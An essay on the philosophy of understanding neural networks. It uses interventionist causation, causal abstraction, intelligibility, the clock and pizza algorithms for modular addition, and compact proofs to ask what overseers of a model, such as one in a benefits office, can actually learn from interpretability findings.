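We can't judge whether somebody understands until we say what they are supposed to understand. Suppose a hospital uses a model to classify photographs of moles as harmless or dangerous. A patient may want to understand why it classified her mole as dangerous. The engineers may want to understand how it classifies moles in general. A cancer researcher may instead want to understand why some moles become dangerous.

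People can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not understand, as long as enough evidence connects what the model has learned with what they are studying. For a model that detects skin cancer from photographs of moles, medical research had already linked the appearance of moles to cancer. Conversely, if the model relied on the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles before photographing them, engineers might understand the model very well and learn nothing about skin.

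Interpretability can aim to explain one of a model's outputs or how the model works as a whole. An attribution graph, which traces influences inside the model as it processes a single input, may help someone understand one output. They may still not understand the model, just as someone who knows why one battle was lost may not understand the war. When Kvanvig writes about understanding, he usually means understanding a whole subject of this kind, with many connected parts.

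John Greco also distinguishes between the object of understanding and its vehicle. The object is the thing a person understands, and the vehicle is the representation through which they understand it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the object is the layout of the streets in Midtown Manhattan and the vehicle is a map. Similarly, a driver who looks at a fuel gauge normally uses it to form a belief about the fuel. A person can also study a vehicle for its own sake, for instance by asking why a map uses one colour for parks and another for hospitals.

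An attribution graph is a vehicle for understanding, and the model is the object to be understood. A trainee could learn what every box and arrow means and read from the graph which feature most influenced the output. To test whether the trainee understands the model, someone would have to ask about a change the graph doesn't show, such as what the model would answer if the prompt named a different city, and then run the model to check. The difference matters because attribution graphs leave out much of the computation, so a person could master one completely and still be wrong about the model.

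A sparse autoencoder's list of features can cause the same confusion. Someone who spends months browsing the list may become an expert on the list itself, but only experiments on the original model will show how much of that expertise applies to it.

### One sentence in a developer's report

Overseers usually receive findings as testimony, and philosophers disagree about whether testimony can convey understanding. One person can easily give another the knowledge that a train arrives at 4:15, but a teacher who understands diabetes can't pass on her understanding as easily. Her students may write down every word and still not understand the disease. Hills explains this by saying that understanding is an ability, and that people can rarely pass on abilities by describing them. Grimm counters with the example of someone who arrives late for a meeting and explains with the single word "traffic".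 The listener understands the delay immediately, but they already knew about roads, cars and rush hours, which is most of what they needed to understand it.

In the invented benefits office example, suppose the developer has now suppressed the feature labelled "fraud" and rerun the application, and the model has recommended approval. She distrusts the label, so she calls it feature F and writes in her report to the city, "Feature F caused the model to recommend rejection." A city official responsible for the office reads this. The sentence is true, the developer is reliable, and the official believes her. How many of Hills's abilities does the official now have?

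She can follow someone else's explanation if it is as short as this one, but she could already do that because she knew what "caused" means. The sentence would not help her follow a fuller account of how F affects later layers. It also doesn't enable her to explain the recommendation in her own words. She could write "led to" instead of "caused", but she couldn't replace "F" with a description because she doesn't know what F responds to.

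The sentence lets her infer from F's activity on this application that the model recommended rejection, but she already knew the outcome. It doesn't let her draw a similar conclusion about a similar application. If another applicant's form activated F half as strongly, or just as strongly but alongside ten years of rent paid on time, she couldn't say what the model would recommend.

When the applicant asks why the model recommended rejecting him, she can correctly answer "feature F". This answer also comes from the sentence, and it resembles the boy's answer about the wiring. She can't correctly explain another rejection, because she doesn't know whether F caused that one too or the model reacted to something else, such as a missing payslip. So the sentence gives her two of the six abilities, but only for the application in the report, and she could exercise both from memory.

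The other accounts give similar results. By Strevens's standard the official has almost no grasp of F, because she couldn't tell which applications would activate it unless the developer sent her a log. The log would be to her what the photographs were to the scanners. On Kvanvig's account, she has been given one connection but can't yet see how it fits with anything else. Sliwa could say she knows too little, since she can't distinguish the many ways F might have led to a rejection. Grimm would be the most generous and credit her with a small amount of understanding, because she can answer one question about how things might have been different. She can infer that the model would not have recommended rejection if F had been inactive. The boy has a similar understanding if he realises that sound wiring would have prevented the fire.

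Philosophers in both camps can therefore agree that she can't say what in the application activated F, how F led to the recommendation, or what the applicant could have written differently to change the result. She can't tell him whether his two recent moves mattered.

The camps are more likely to disagree about how to help her. If she lacks knowledge, the developer should write a longer report that describes what activates F and what can outweigh it. If she lacks an ability, a longer report might not be enough, just as the biology student might memorize the definition of effective population and still be unable to use it. The official would then need to practice working out recommendations herself. How much of either she needs depends on what she already knows. Another developer who had worked with F for months might read the same sentence and see at once which other applicants were likely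 to have been rejected for the same reason, just as the doctor learned more than the other friend from the words "small cell carcinoma". The city could test whether the official had caught up by giving her an application she had never seen, with F's activation marked on it, and asking what the model would recommend.

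## Knowing what would have happened otherwise

To pass the city's test, the official would have to say what the model would do with an application that isn't in the developer's report. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation around questions like this, and some researchers who study what neural networks compute have adopted his theory as a standard for their explanations.

### Interventions and invariance

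When a barometer's needle drops, a storm often follows, so people can predict storms from the needle. Pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm, because the needle and the weather both depend on air pressure. In 2003 Woodward based his account of causes on this difference. In his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X regardless of what normally sets it, and it must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. It must also be unrelated to the other causes of Y. Someone who pushed the needle only when storm clouds had already gathered would break this last rule, and might wrongly conclude that pushing the needle causes storms.

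Suppressing a feature is an attempt at such an intervention. The developer in the benefits office sets feature F to zero whatever the application contains. But if this also disturbs other features that the recommendation depends on, those features may have changed the recommendation, and she can't conclude that F made the difference.

A relation between X and Y is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on X. A spring that stretches 2 centimetres for every kilogram hung from it will keep doing so as someone adds weights, until the load deforms it. Woodward doesn't require the relation to hold for every load. The link between the needle and the storm isn't invariant, however good the forecasts were, because it fails as soon as anyone moves the needle by hand. Siegel explains in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility* that Woodward and Christopher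 Hitchcock consider an explanation deeper when its central relation holds under a wider range of interventions.

A spring is 6 centimetres longer than usual because a 3-kilogram load hangs from it. Anyone who knows that the spring stretches 2 centimetres per kilogram can work out that a 2-kilogram load would have stretched it 4 centimetres, and that without a load it would not have stretched at all. On Woodward's account, the relation between load and stretch explains the spring's length because it lets us answer what-if questions like these.

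### Understanding as the ability to answer

Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski apply the same standard to people. They hold that understanding is the ability to answer what-if questions, and that a person understands more if they can answer more of these questions correctly and with more precision. The abilities Hills describes overlap with this one, but Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's main test is whether a person can say what would happen if conditions changed.

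They also name five ways one explanation can be better than another. It can depend less on background conditions. It can specify more precisely what it explains, such as why the model gave an application a score of 5 rather than 3, not just why it rejected the application. It can be more accurate, or fit better with what people already know. It can also be easier to follow, so that people see what it implies and where it stops applying. Improving one of these qualities can worsen another. For example, a developer who corrects every small inaccuracy in an explanation of feature F may make it unusable for caseworkers.

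Siegel accepts Woodward's view of explanation but denies that having an explanation amounts to understanding. Siegel uses a story by the philosopher David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job at a new university, where they meet a partner and have children and eventually grandchildren. "Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist" is true, but it would baffle anyone who didn't know the story. It would be just as baffling with more causes added, such as that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis's work. Adding the job, the partner and the children instead makes sense of it at once. Siegel argues that the two longer explanations answer the same number of what-if questions, so that number can't account for the difference in understanding.

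Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could reply that the two versions answer different questions. A reader who knows about the partner, unlike one who knows only about the post and the committee, can work out that the grandchildren might still have existed if the candidate had reached the same university without Lewis's help. This reply seems right to me, but accepting it means giving up the idea that counting answers measures understanding.

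An overseer needs answers to the questions her task raises, and no number of answers to other questions can make up for a missing one.

Another objection is that some explanations don't mention causes. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, and no intervention could make it so. Some failures in neural networks have the same kind of explanation. Suppose engineers try to train a single neuron to be active when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and the neuron is active whenever the sum of its weighted inputs is positive. The sum is the first weight for the inputs 1 and 0, and the second weight for 0 and 1, so both weights must be positive. But then the sum for 1 and 1 is also positive and the neuron is active when it shouldn't be, so every training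 run will fail for a purely arithmetic reason.

Woodward allowed for non-causal explanations, which he thought also answer what-if questions, although the changes they describe are not interventions. An engineer who follows the argument about the neuron can say that training could have succeeded if the task had been to detect at least one 1. So the objection limits the theory of interventions more than it limits the test of understanding. Besides, most questions overseers ask about a model's decisions are causal.

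### The applicant's question in numbers

In the benefits office, the developer has shown that the model recommends approval when she suppresses the "fraud" feature. A simplified version of the model shows how much this leaves open. Let m be 1 if a document is missing from the application, such as a payslip, and 0 if it is there. Let d be 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and 0 otherwise. Let f be 1 if the "fraud" feature is active and 0 if it is not. The model computes

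score = 2m + 3f

and recommends rejection if the score is above 2. The developer has two hypotheses about what activates the feature. Under hypothesis A, f is 1 only when a document is missing and the applicant lives in the district. Under hypothesis B, f is 1 whenever the applicant lives in the district.

| Application | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| Document supplied, other district | 0, approve | 0, approve |
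| Document missing, other district | 2, approve | 2, approve |
| Document supplied, this district | 0, approve | 3, reject |
| Document missing, this district | 5, reject | 5, reject |

The applicant lives in the district and has left out his payslip. Under both hypotheses, the feature is active, the score is 5 and the model recommends rejection. If the developer sets f to 0, the score falls to 2 under both, and the model recommends approval. The claim "Feature F caused the model to recommend rejection" is therefore true under both hypotheses.

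The applicant wants to know whether sending the payslip would have helped. Under A it would have, because the score would drop to 0. Under B the score would still be 3, and he would be rejected anyway because of where he lives. To find out which is right, the developer has to change the application itself, or find a complete application from the same district and check whether the feature is active there. Forcing f to different values can't settle the question, because the feature has the same effect on the score under A and B, which differ only in what activates it.

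### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Hypotheses A and B are small algorithms that might describe what a network computes. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) require that each variable in the algorithm correspond to its own group of variables in the network, and that changing a variable or its group have matching effects. They want to rule out "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have no connection with the model's internal workings.

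The usual test is an interchange intervention, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the network into another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

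Suppose the base input is two squares and two circles. Both pairs match, so the right answer is yes. The source input is a square with a circle, and a star with a moon. Neither pair matches, so the right answer is again yes. To test whether a network uses the algorithm, a researcher would:

1. run the algorithm on the base input, but replace its result for the first pair with the result from the source input. The first pair now counts as different and the second as matching, so the algorithm answers no;
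2. run the network on the source input and record the activations that are supposed to hold the result for the first pair;
3. run the network on the base input, overwrite the same activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish;
4. check whether the network also answers no.

A "no" from the network is informative because the network outputs "yes" for both inputs when nobody intervenes. Another advantage of the procedure, noted in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is that it sets activations only to values they would take on some input, whereas other methods add noise or fix activations at a constant.

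Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = k / n

Here n is the number of swaps they try, and k is the number of those swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the outputs agree after 940 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.94. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) treats this proportion as a graded measure of how well an algorithm describes a network. On a question with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 0.5.

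An interchange intervention can separate hypotheses A and B, which forcing f to 0 could not do, because the value it copies into the base run depends on the source input. The base input is the applicant's form, and the source input is the same form with the payslip attached. Under A, f is inactive on the source, so copying its value into the base run lowers the score to 2 and the model recommends approval. Under B, f is active on both forms, so the score stays at 5.

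### Finding where a variable is

So far the researcher has known which activations to copy, but in practice a network may spread one variable across many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. If their values are 5 and 1, then a is 3 and b is 2. To change a to 7 without changing b, a researcher has to calculate a and b from the two values, replace a, and convert the result back into neuron values, which gives 9 and 5.

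Distributed alignment search finds such translations automatically. Researchers choose an algorithm and train a mapping from the network's activations to a new set of variables until swaps among these variables have the effects that the algorithm predicts. In a network trained on the task with two pairs, researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons, but Geiger and colleagues report that rotating the activations was enough to produce a match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports perfect alignments for simple equality relations. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods for locating variables in language models, this search did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons.

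A flexible mapping can also find a variable that no part of the system holds. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit in which one part records whether the first pair of objects matches. Another part computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies it. No part records whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can recover this from the two parts, because the second pair matches exactly when their values agree. Under this mapping, the circuit appears to check each pair and compare the results, and it responds to the right interventions as if it did.

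### A proof that almost everything fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers allow mappings of any complexity, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given a few further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Every layer must keep enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and for every output, each layer must have some state that produces it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps.

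Roughly, the proof works because the activations completely identify the input. An unrestricted mapping can use them to compute what the algorithm would do, then produce new activations that make the network give the same answer. The network only has to be controllable, because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm. We therefore learn very little from a perfect score about how the network reached its answers before anyone intervened.

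The theorem concerns algorithms that compute the same outputs in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) also argues that many algorithms can fit one network. The theorem doesn't make hypotheses A and B equally good, because they disagree about complete applications from the district and only one can match the model's recommendations.

A mapping that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a small network for the task with two pairs. Rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which might suggest that the network had finished using the variables by then. With more complex mappings, the difference between layers disappeared. The more complex mappings even reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

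They then tested language models on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that "Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. Of the trained models, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights had learned the task. Complex mappings nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the mappings also fitted networks that couldn't.

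Simple mappings gave more sensible results. As the largest model trained, the accuracy of a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to take this as a sign that the model stores the information in a simple form, but admitted that they couldn't justify the inference formally. Their dilemma is that researchers who allow only simple mappings may miss information that a network stores in a complicated way, but have no principled point at which to stop once they allow complicated ones.

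### Prediction as a reply

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They think even a contrived mapping meets all the requirements of Woodward's theory if the only aim is to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, because a researcher can use it to work out which changes to make and what will follow. But they don't think every such mapping is a good explanation. People almost always want to predict what a model will do in cases they haven't tested, such as on unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and the task itself may have no sharp boundary.

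A child who really uses the algorithm for two pairs should still manage the task when arrows replace the shapes, if they can tell up from down. Similarly, if a network really uses an algorithm, knowing that algorithm should help researchers predict the network's answers to new versions of a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with simple mappings helped with such predictions, for example when a question about prices used a different currency.

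The experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this reply. Their complex mappings worked on new test sentences, but accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. A researcher who had tested only familiar names would have missed the failure. Defending causal abstraction this way therefore requires more than high accuracy on the swaps a researcher happened to choose, which is weak evidence. The researcher also has to show that the algorithm predicts something the mapping was not trained to produce.

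Restricting researchers to simple mappings doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made a language model falsely appear to follow an absurd grammar rule, in which "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". One pattern in the model's activations distinguishes male from female subjects, and another influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. A mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation linked the two patterns. When the researchers used this mapping to copy the supposed variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the model shifted towards the plural verb.

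Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so the mistake is harmless. The same researchers found a more worrying example in arithmetic, where a model might plausibly track whether to carry the one. They found a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to do this, since swapping its value could change the answer to 27 plus 64 from 91 to 81. Yet when they removed the two dimensions of activation that contained the variable, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seemed to need it. This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

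### Activations, inputs and deployments

The false rule of grammar shows why overseers have to be clear about which what-if question a finding answers. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman changes the model's activations and makes a plural verb more likely, but if the input sentence had itself been about a woman, the model would still prefer "is". Overseers therefore can't infer the effect of changing the input from the effect of changing the activations, or vice versa.

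By suppressing the "fraud" feature, the developer learns what the model would have done with different activations. The applicant can't change the activations, but he can send a payslip, so he needs to know what the model would have done with different inputs. The developer could find out by attaching the payslip and running the model again, without any interpretability tool. To repair the model, though, she does need to know about activations, because she may change them. Even then, she should check that her intervention leaves the model in a state it could reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with interventions that fail this check.

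City officials also have to ask about deployments, meaning the conditions in which people use the model. They need to know what would happen if the city redrew the district's boundaries, added a question to the form or started using the model for school places, or if the developer trained the model further. Hypothesis A might describe the present model perfectly and become false after an update. In Woodward's terms, the relation between the payslip and the recommendation may be invariant when applicants change their documents, yet unstable when the city changes the form.

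### A diagram and the person who reads it

Someone reading a correct diagram of a model may still be unable to work out an answer that the diagram contains. The model's weights are an extreme case. They determine what the model would do after any change to its inputs or activations, but a person can't work that out just by reading them.

A causal map shows variables, which can take different values, and the arrows between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grimm calls such maps "mobile" and holds that a person who understands one must be able to imagine changing a value and anticipate which other values will change and which will stay the same.

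Suppose the developer establishes that hypothesis A is correct and sends the official the formula score = 2m + 3md, which gives every answer in the table. The official can use it if she sees that supplying the document makes m zero, which removes both terms. Under hypothesis B, the formula would be 2m + 3d, and supplying the document would leave the 3d in place. An official who doesn't see how supplying the document changes the score could have the correct formula and still be unable to advise any applicant.

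She could also do without the formula if the developer gave her a button that reran the model on an altered application. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski are fairly accepting of such aids, since they think people often reason with models and other external tools. With the button, she could learn whether this applicant's payslip would have made a difference, and he may not care how she found out. But if the head of the office asked which rejected applicants should be invited to send a missing document, she would have to rerun every application. If she could reason with the formula, she could answer at once that sending the document would help those who live in the district, and she could say so before next month's applications arrived.

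## Intelligibility, or when an explanation is simple enough to use

The official can reason with the formula 2m + 3md because it is short. A formula with four hundred terms might match the model more closely, but she would need a computer to use it, so she could just run the model instead.

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2003) base their account of understanding on intelligibility. They hold that a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise its characteristic consequences without making exact calculations. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Heating a gas in a sealed container makes its molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A physicist can therefore see that the pressure will rise, and needs the equations only to calculate how much.

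Someone who has never learned to think about colliding particles can't do this with the same theory, so intelligibility depends on a person's skills as well as on the theory. It also changes over time. Christiaan Huygens found Newton's gravity unintelligible because it acted across empty space, while later physicists grew up with the idea and used it easily. The form of a theory matters too. In the 1920s many physicists preferred Schrödinger's version of quantum mechanics to Heisenberg's, although the two are mathematically equivalent, partly because they could picture Schrödinger's waves.

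Intelligibility depends on the person using the explanation, so anyone who calls an explanation of a model intelligible has to say to whom. That doesn't make it a matter of taste, any more than whether a swimmer can cross a lake is a matter of opinion because it depends on the swimmer. De Regt's criterion concerns what a person can do with a theory, which other people can test, and not whether the theory feels clear. He also requires an explanation to be consistent and to fit the evidence, so finding astrology easy to use doesn't give an astrologer understanding.

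### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed in 2019 that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, a person understands something better if they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can work out where it will be at any moment without a long list of positions. A list of random digits has no pattern that would let anyone shorten it, so there is nothing in it to understand.

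Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this to neural networks. A network that answers correctly on new inputs must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and a good explanation should describe that regularity more briefly than the weights do. They add that brevity isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the document it encodes, but nobody learns more by reading the zip file. A person must also be able to use the shorter description, so de Regt's question about the person's skills applies here too.

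### Adding on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example of compressing a network. The researchers trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which is ordinary addition except that the numbers start again from 0 after 112, so 100 plus 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). At first it memorised these and did badly on the others, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

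The network could no longer be relying on a memorised table, since it was answering sums it had never seen. Nanda and colleagues examined its weights and activations and concluded that it does the following:

1. It places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by the angle's cosine and sine. With k = 1 the numbers follow one another like the hours on a clock, and with k = 14 each number is 14 places further round than the one before.
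2. It combines the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The result is the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same place.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
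4. It adds up these cosines over several frequencies and chooses the answer with the highest total.

This network used five frequencies. Leaving out the weight that each one receives, the score for an answer is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would hardly distinguish the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies 112 places round the circle, one short of a full turn, and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At k = 35, the same wrong answer lies almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

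The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 addition problems, more than 1.4 million in total. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores.

A formula can fit this well by coincidence, so the researchers also changed the network to see whether it depended on these frequencies. The activations of 433 of its 512 neurons closely followed simple formulas that each used a single frequency. When the researchers replaced those activations with the formulas' values, the network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much higher, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

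By de Regt's criterion, this algorithm is intelligible to anyone who can think about angles on a circle. They can see why the network handles sums it wasn't trained on, and why it would confuse certain answers if someone removed all but one of its frequencies. Someone who has forgotten what a cosine is could follow the comparison with a clock, but would have to take the second step on trust.

### The same sums by another method

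Networks with a similar design can add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used the method above, which they called the clock. Others also placed the numbers on a circle but then took the point halfway between the two inputs.

A clock face shows how this can work. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 4, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 3 to 9. Every other sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza because the lines cut the face into thin slices. The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other, because their midpoint is then the centre of the clock, whatever their sum. For example, 12 and 6 add up to 6,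 and 1 and 7 add up to 8, but both pairs have the same midpoint.

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for pairs of inputs certain distances apart. A clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

Someone could therefore describe a pizza network as a clock and still predict all its answers to ordinary sums correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call this description behaviourally faithful, because it gives the same outputs as the network. They reserve the term "explanatorily faithful" for a description whose intermediate steps also match the network's. Confusing the two methods wouldn't affect an overseer's prediction for 10 plus 20, but it would lead to a wrong prediction about the damaged network.

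*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these networks all share one algorithm when researchers describe them more abstractly. This needn't contradict Zhong and colleagues, because networks can share an algorithm at one level of description and differ at a more detailed level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can only interpret a network at some scale of precision, and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Both choices depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee how it will behave.

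How simple an explanation looks also depends on the analyst's tools. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and for some time their method looked much messier than the one for addition because it seemed to involve every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to researchers' use of a mathematical transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter.

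The network turns multiplication into addition, a method that is easy to check by hand modulo 7. The powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, which are 3² and 3³, we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Anyone who labels each number by its exponent can therefore multiply by adding, as on a clock. Networks that had seemed uninterpretable became intelligible when researchers changed their method of studying them.

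### Choosing between explanations

Making an explanation more or less precise won't resolve every disagreement about a mechanism. Two teams studied networks trained to find the single rearrangement of a set of objects that has the same effect as two rearrangements in a row. They proposed inconsistent mechanisms, although each had seemed valid.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this dispute to argue that the field needs general standards for preferring one explanation to another. It draws these standards from the philosophy of science and calls them explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One virtue, accuracy, is how well an explanation fits the data its author already had. Another, fruitfulness, is how well it fits data that arrived later, much as developers test a model on examples kept out of its training.

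A good explanation is also hard to vary. If a developer labels a feature "fraud" and then finds it active on tax guidance, she can change the label to "fraud or official language", and extend it again when the feature is active on a parking notice. An explanation that can be revised to fit any new result was never closely tied to the evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that sparse autoencoders leave too much room for such adjustments, since researchers can always add features or allow more of them to be active at once.

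They give simplicity special importance but admit that people measure it in different ways. One can count the things an explanation mentions or the information needed to write it down, and these measures can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes each activation with five features from a list of a million, and another uses eight from a list of a thousand. The first uses fewer features, but picking one item from a million takes about 20 bits of information and picking one from a thousand takes about 10, so the first needs about 100 bits to name its features and the second about 80.

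Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that most current methods do poorly at unification, which means explaining many behaviours with the same few parts or laws. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. An overseer could look up many features in such a catalogue, but it would give them little help in reasoning about the model.

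These virtues are meant to indicate that an explanation is true, not that people can use it. An explanation of the network that adds modulo 113 could be accurate, unified and very short, and a reader who doesn't know trigonometry still couldn't follow it. Philosophers also disagree about whether simplicity is evidence of truth at all. The networks that use several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once are a reason for caution, because they suggest that the simplest algorithm for a task may not be the one that training produced.

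### Understanding measured by a proof

Some researchers have tried to measure how much an explanation achieves without relying on anyone's impression of it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to prove facts about its behaviour with less work than running it on every input. A good explanation should therefore lead to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the model's actual accuracy.

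They tested this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The models work by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern, with averages across the models:

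| Proof | Calculations needed | Numbers left unexplained | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Treat the model's main parts separately | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the mechanism | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less calculation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is shorter again but guarantees much less about the same models. Gross and colleagues attribute the loss to places where the explanation doesn't quite match the model. In a real model these small errors often cancel out, but unless someone can explain why, a proof must assume the worst case, in which they add up at every step. The researchers found that this could reduce the guarantee to almost nothing, and they consider it the main obstacle to proofs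 about larger models.

The method has since helped with the dispute about shuffles. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both earlier teams had missed and combined the two teams' explanations into one. For networks that combine shuffles of five objects, proofs based on the new explanation ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation. That is a good reason to prefer the new one, although more than half of the networks still lack a strong guarantee.

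Proofs also exposed a gap in the explanation of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the network's block of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that describing the block by running it on every input takes as much work as checking it with no explanation. They studied pizza networks and found that each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles students draw to estimate the area under a curve. They could then put an upper limit on the whole block's error without trying every pair of numbers.

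People wrote all of these proofs by hand for very small networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers of a model with one list of features. The proof treats each neuron as if a single feature controlled it, so the error grows when other features matter too. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the features' total influence on a neuron, on average. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this to 60% with almost no downside. Even so, the researchers got useful guarantees only for single blocks of neurons, not for a whole model.

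A short proof can still be unintelligible. A computer checks these proofs, so a person could accept the 95% guarantee without being able to say how the model picks the largest number. The method also needs a precise definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for addition, but the benefits office has no formula for a fair decision. Proofs are better at showing that an explanation leaves something out, as with the neurons that add, than at showing that an overseer has understood it.

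### Useful falsehoods and rare cases

Every explanation short enough to use leaves something out, and many include statements that are strictly false. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by treating the molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks they contribute to understanding, because ignoring the size of the molecules makes it easier to see what nearly all gases have in common.

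William Fleisher applied this idea to AI in 2022, in reply to critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin had argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that matched the model completely would just be the model. For important decisions, she recommends using models simple enough to read directly. Fleisher replied that an explanation can be wrong in places and still provide understanding, as the theory of ideal gases does. In his view, the simpler formulas that LIME produces are idealised models of a system and can highlight the factors that matter.

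Fleisher is right that inaccuracy alone doesn't disqualify an explanation, but physicists also know when the ideal gas model becomes unreliable, for instance when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. Similarly, the researchers who studied addition modulo 113 could discard everything except five frequencies and then check all 12,769 sums to confirm they had lost nothing important, but nobody can check every input to a language model.

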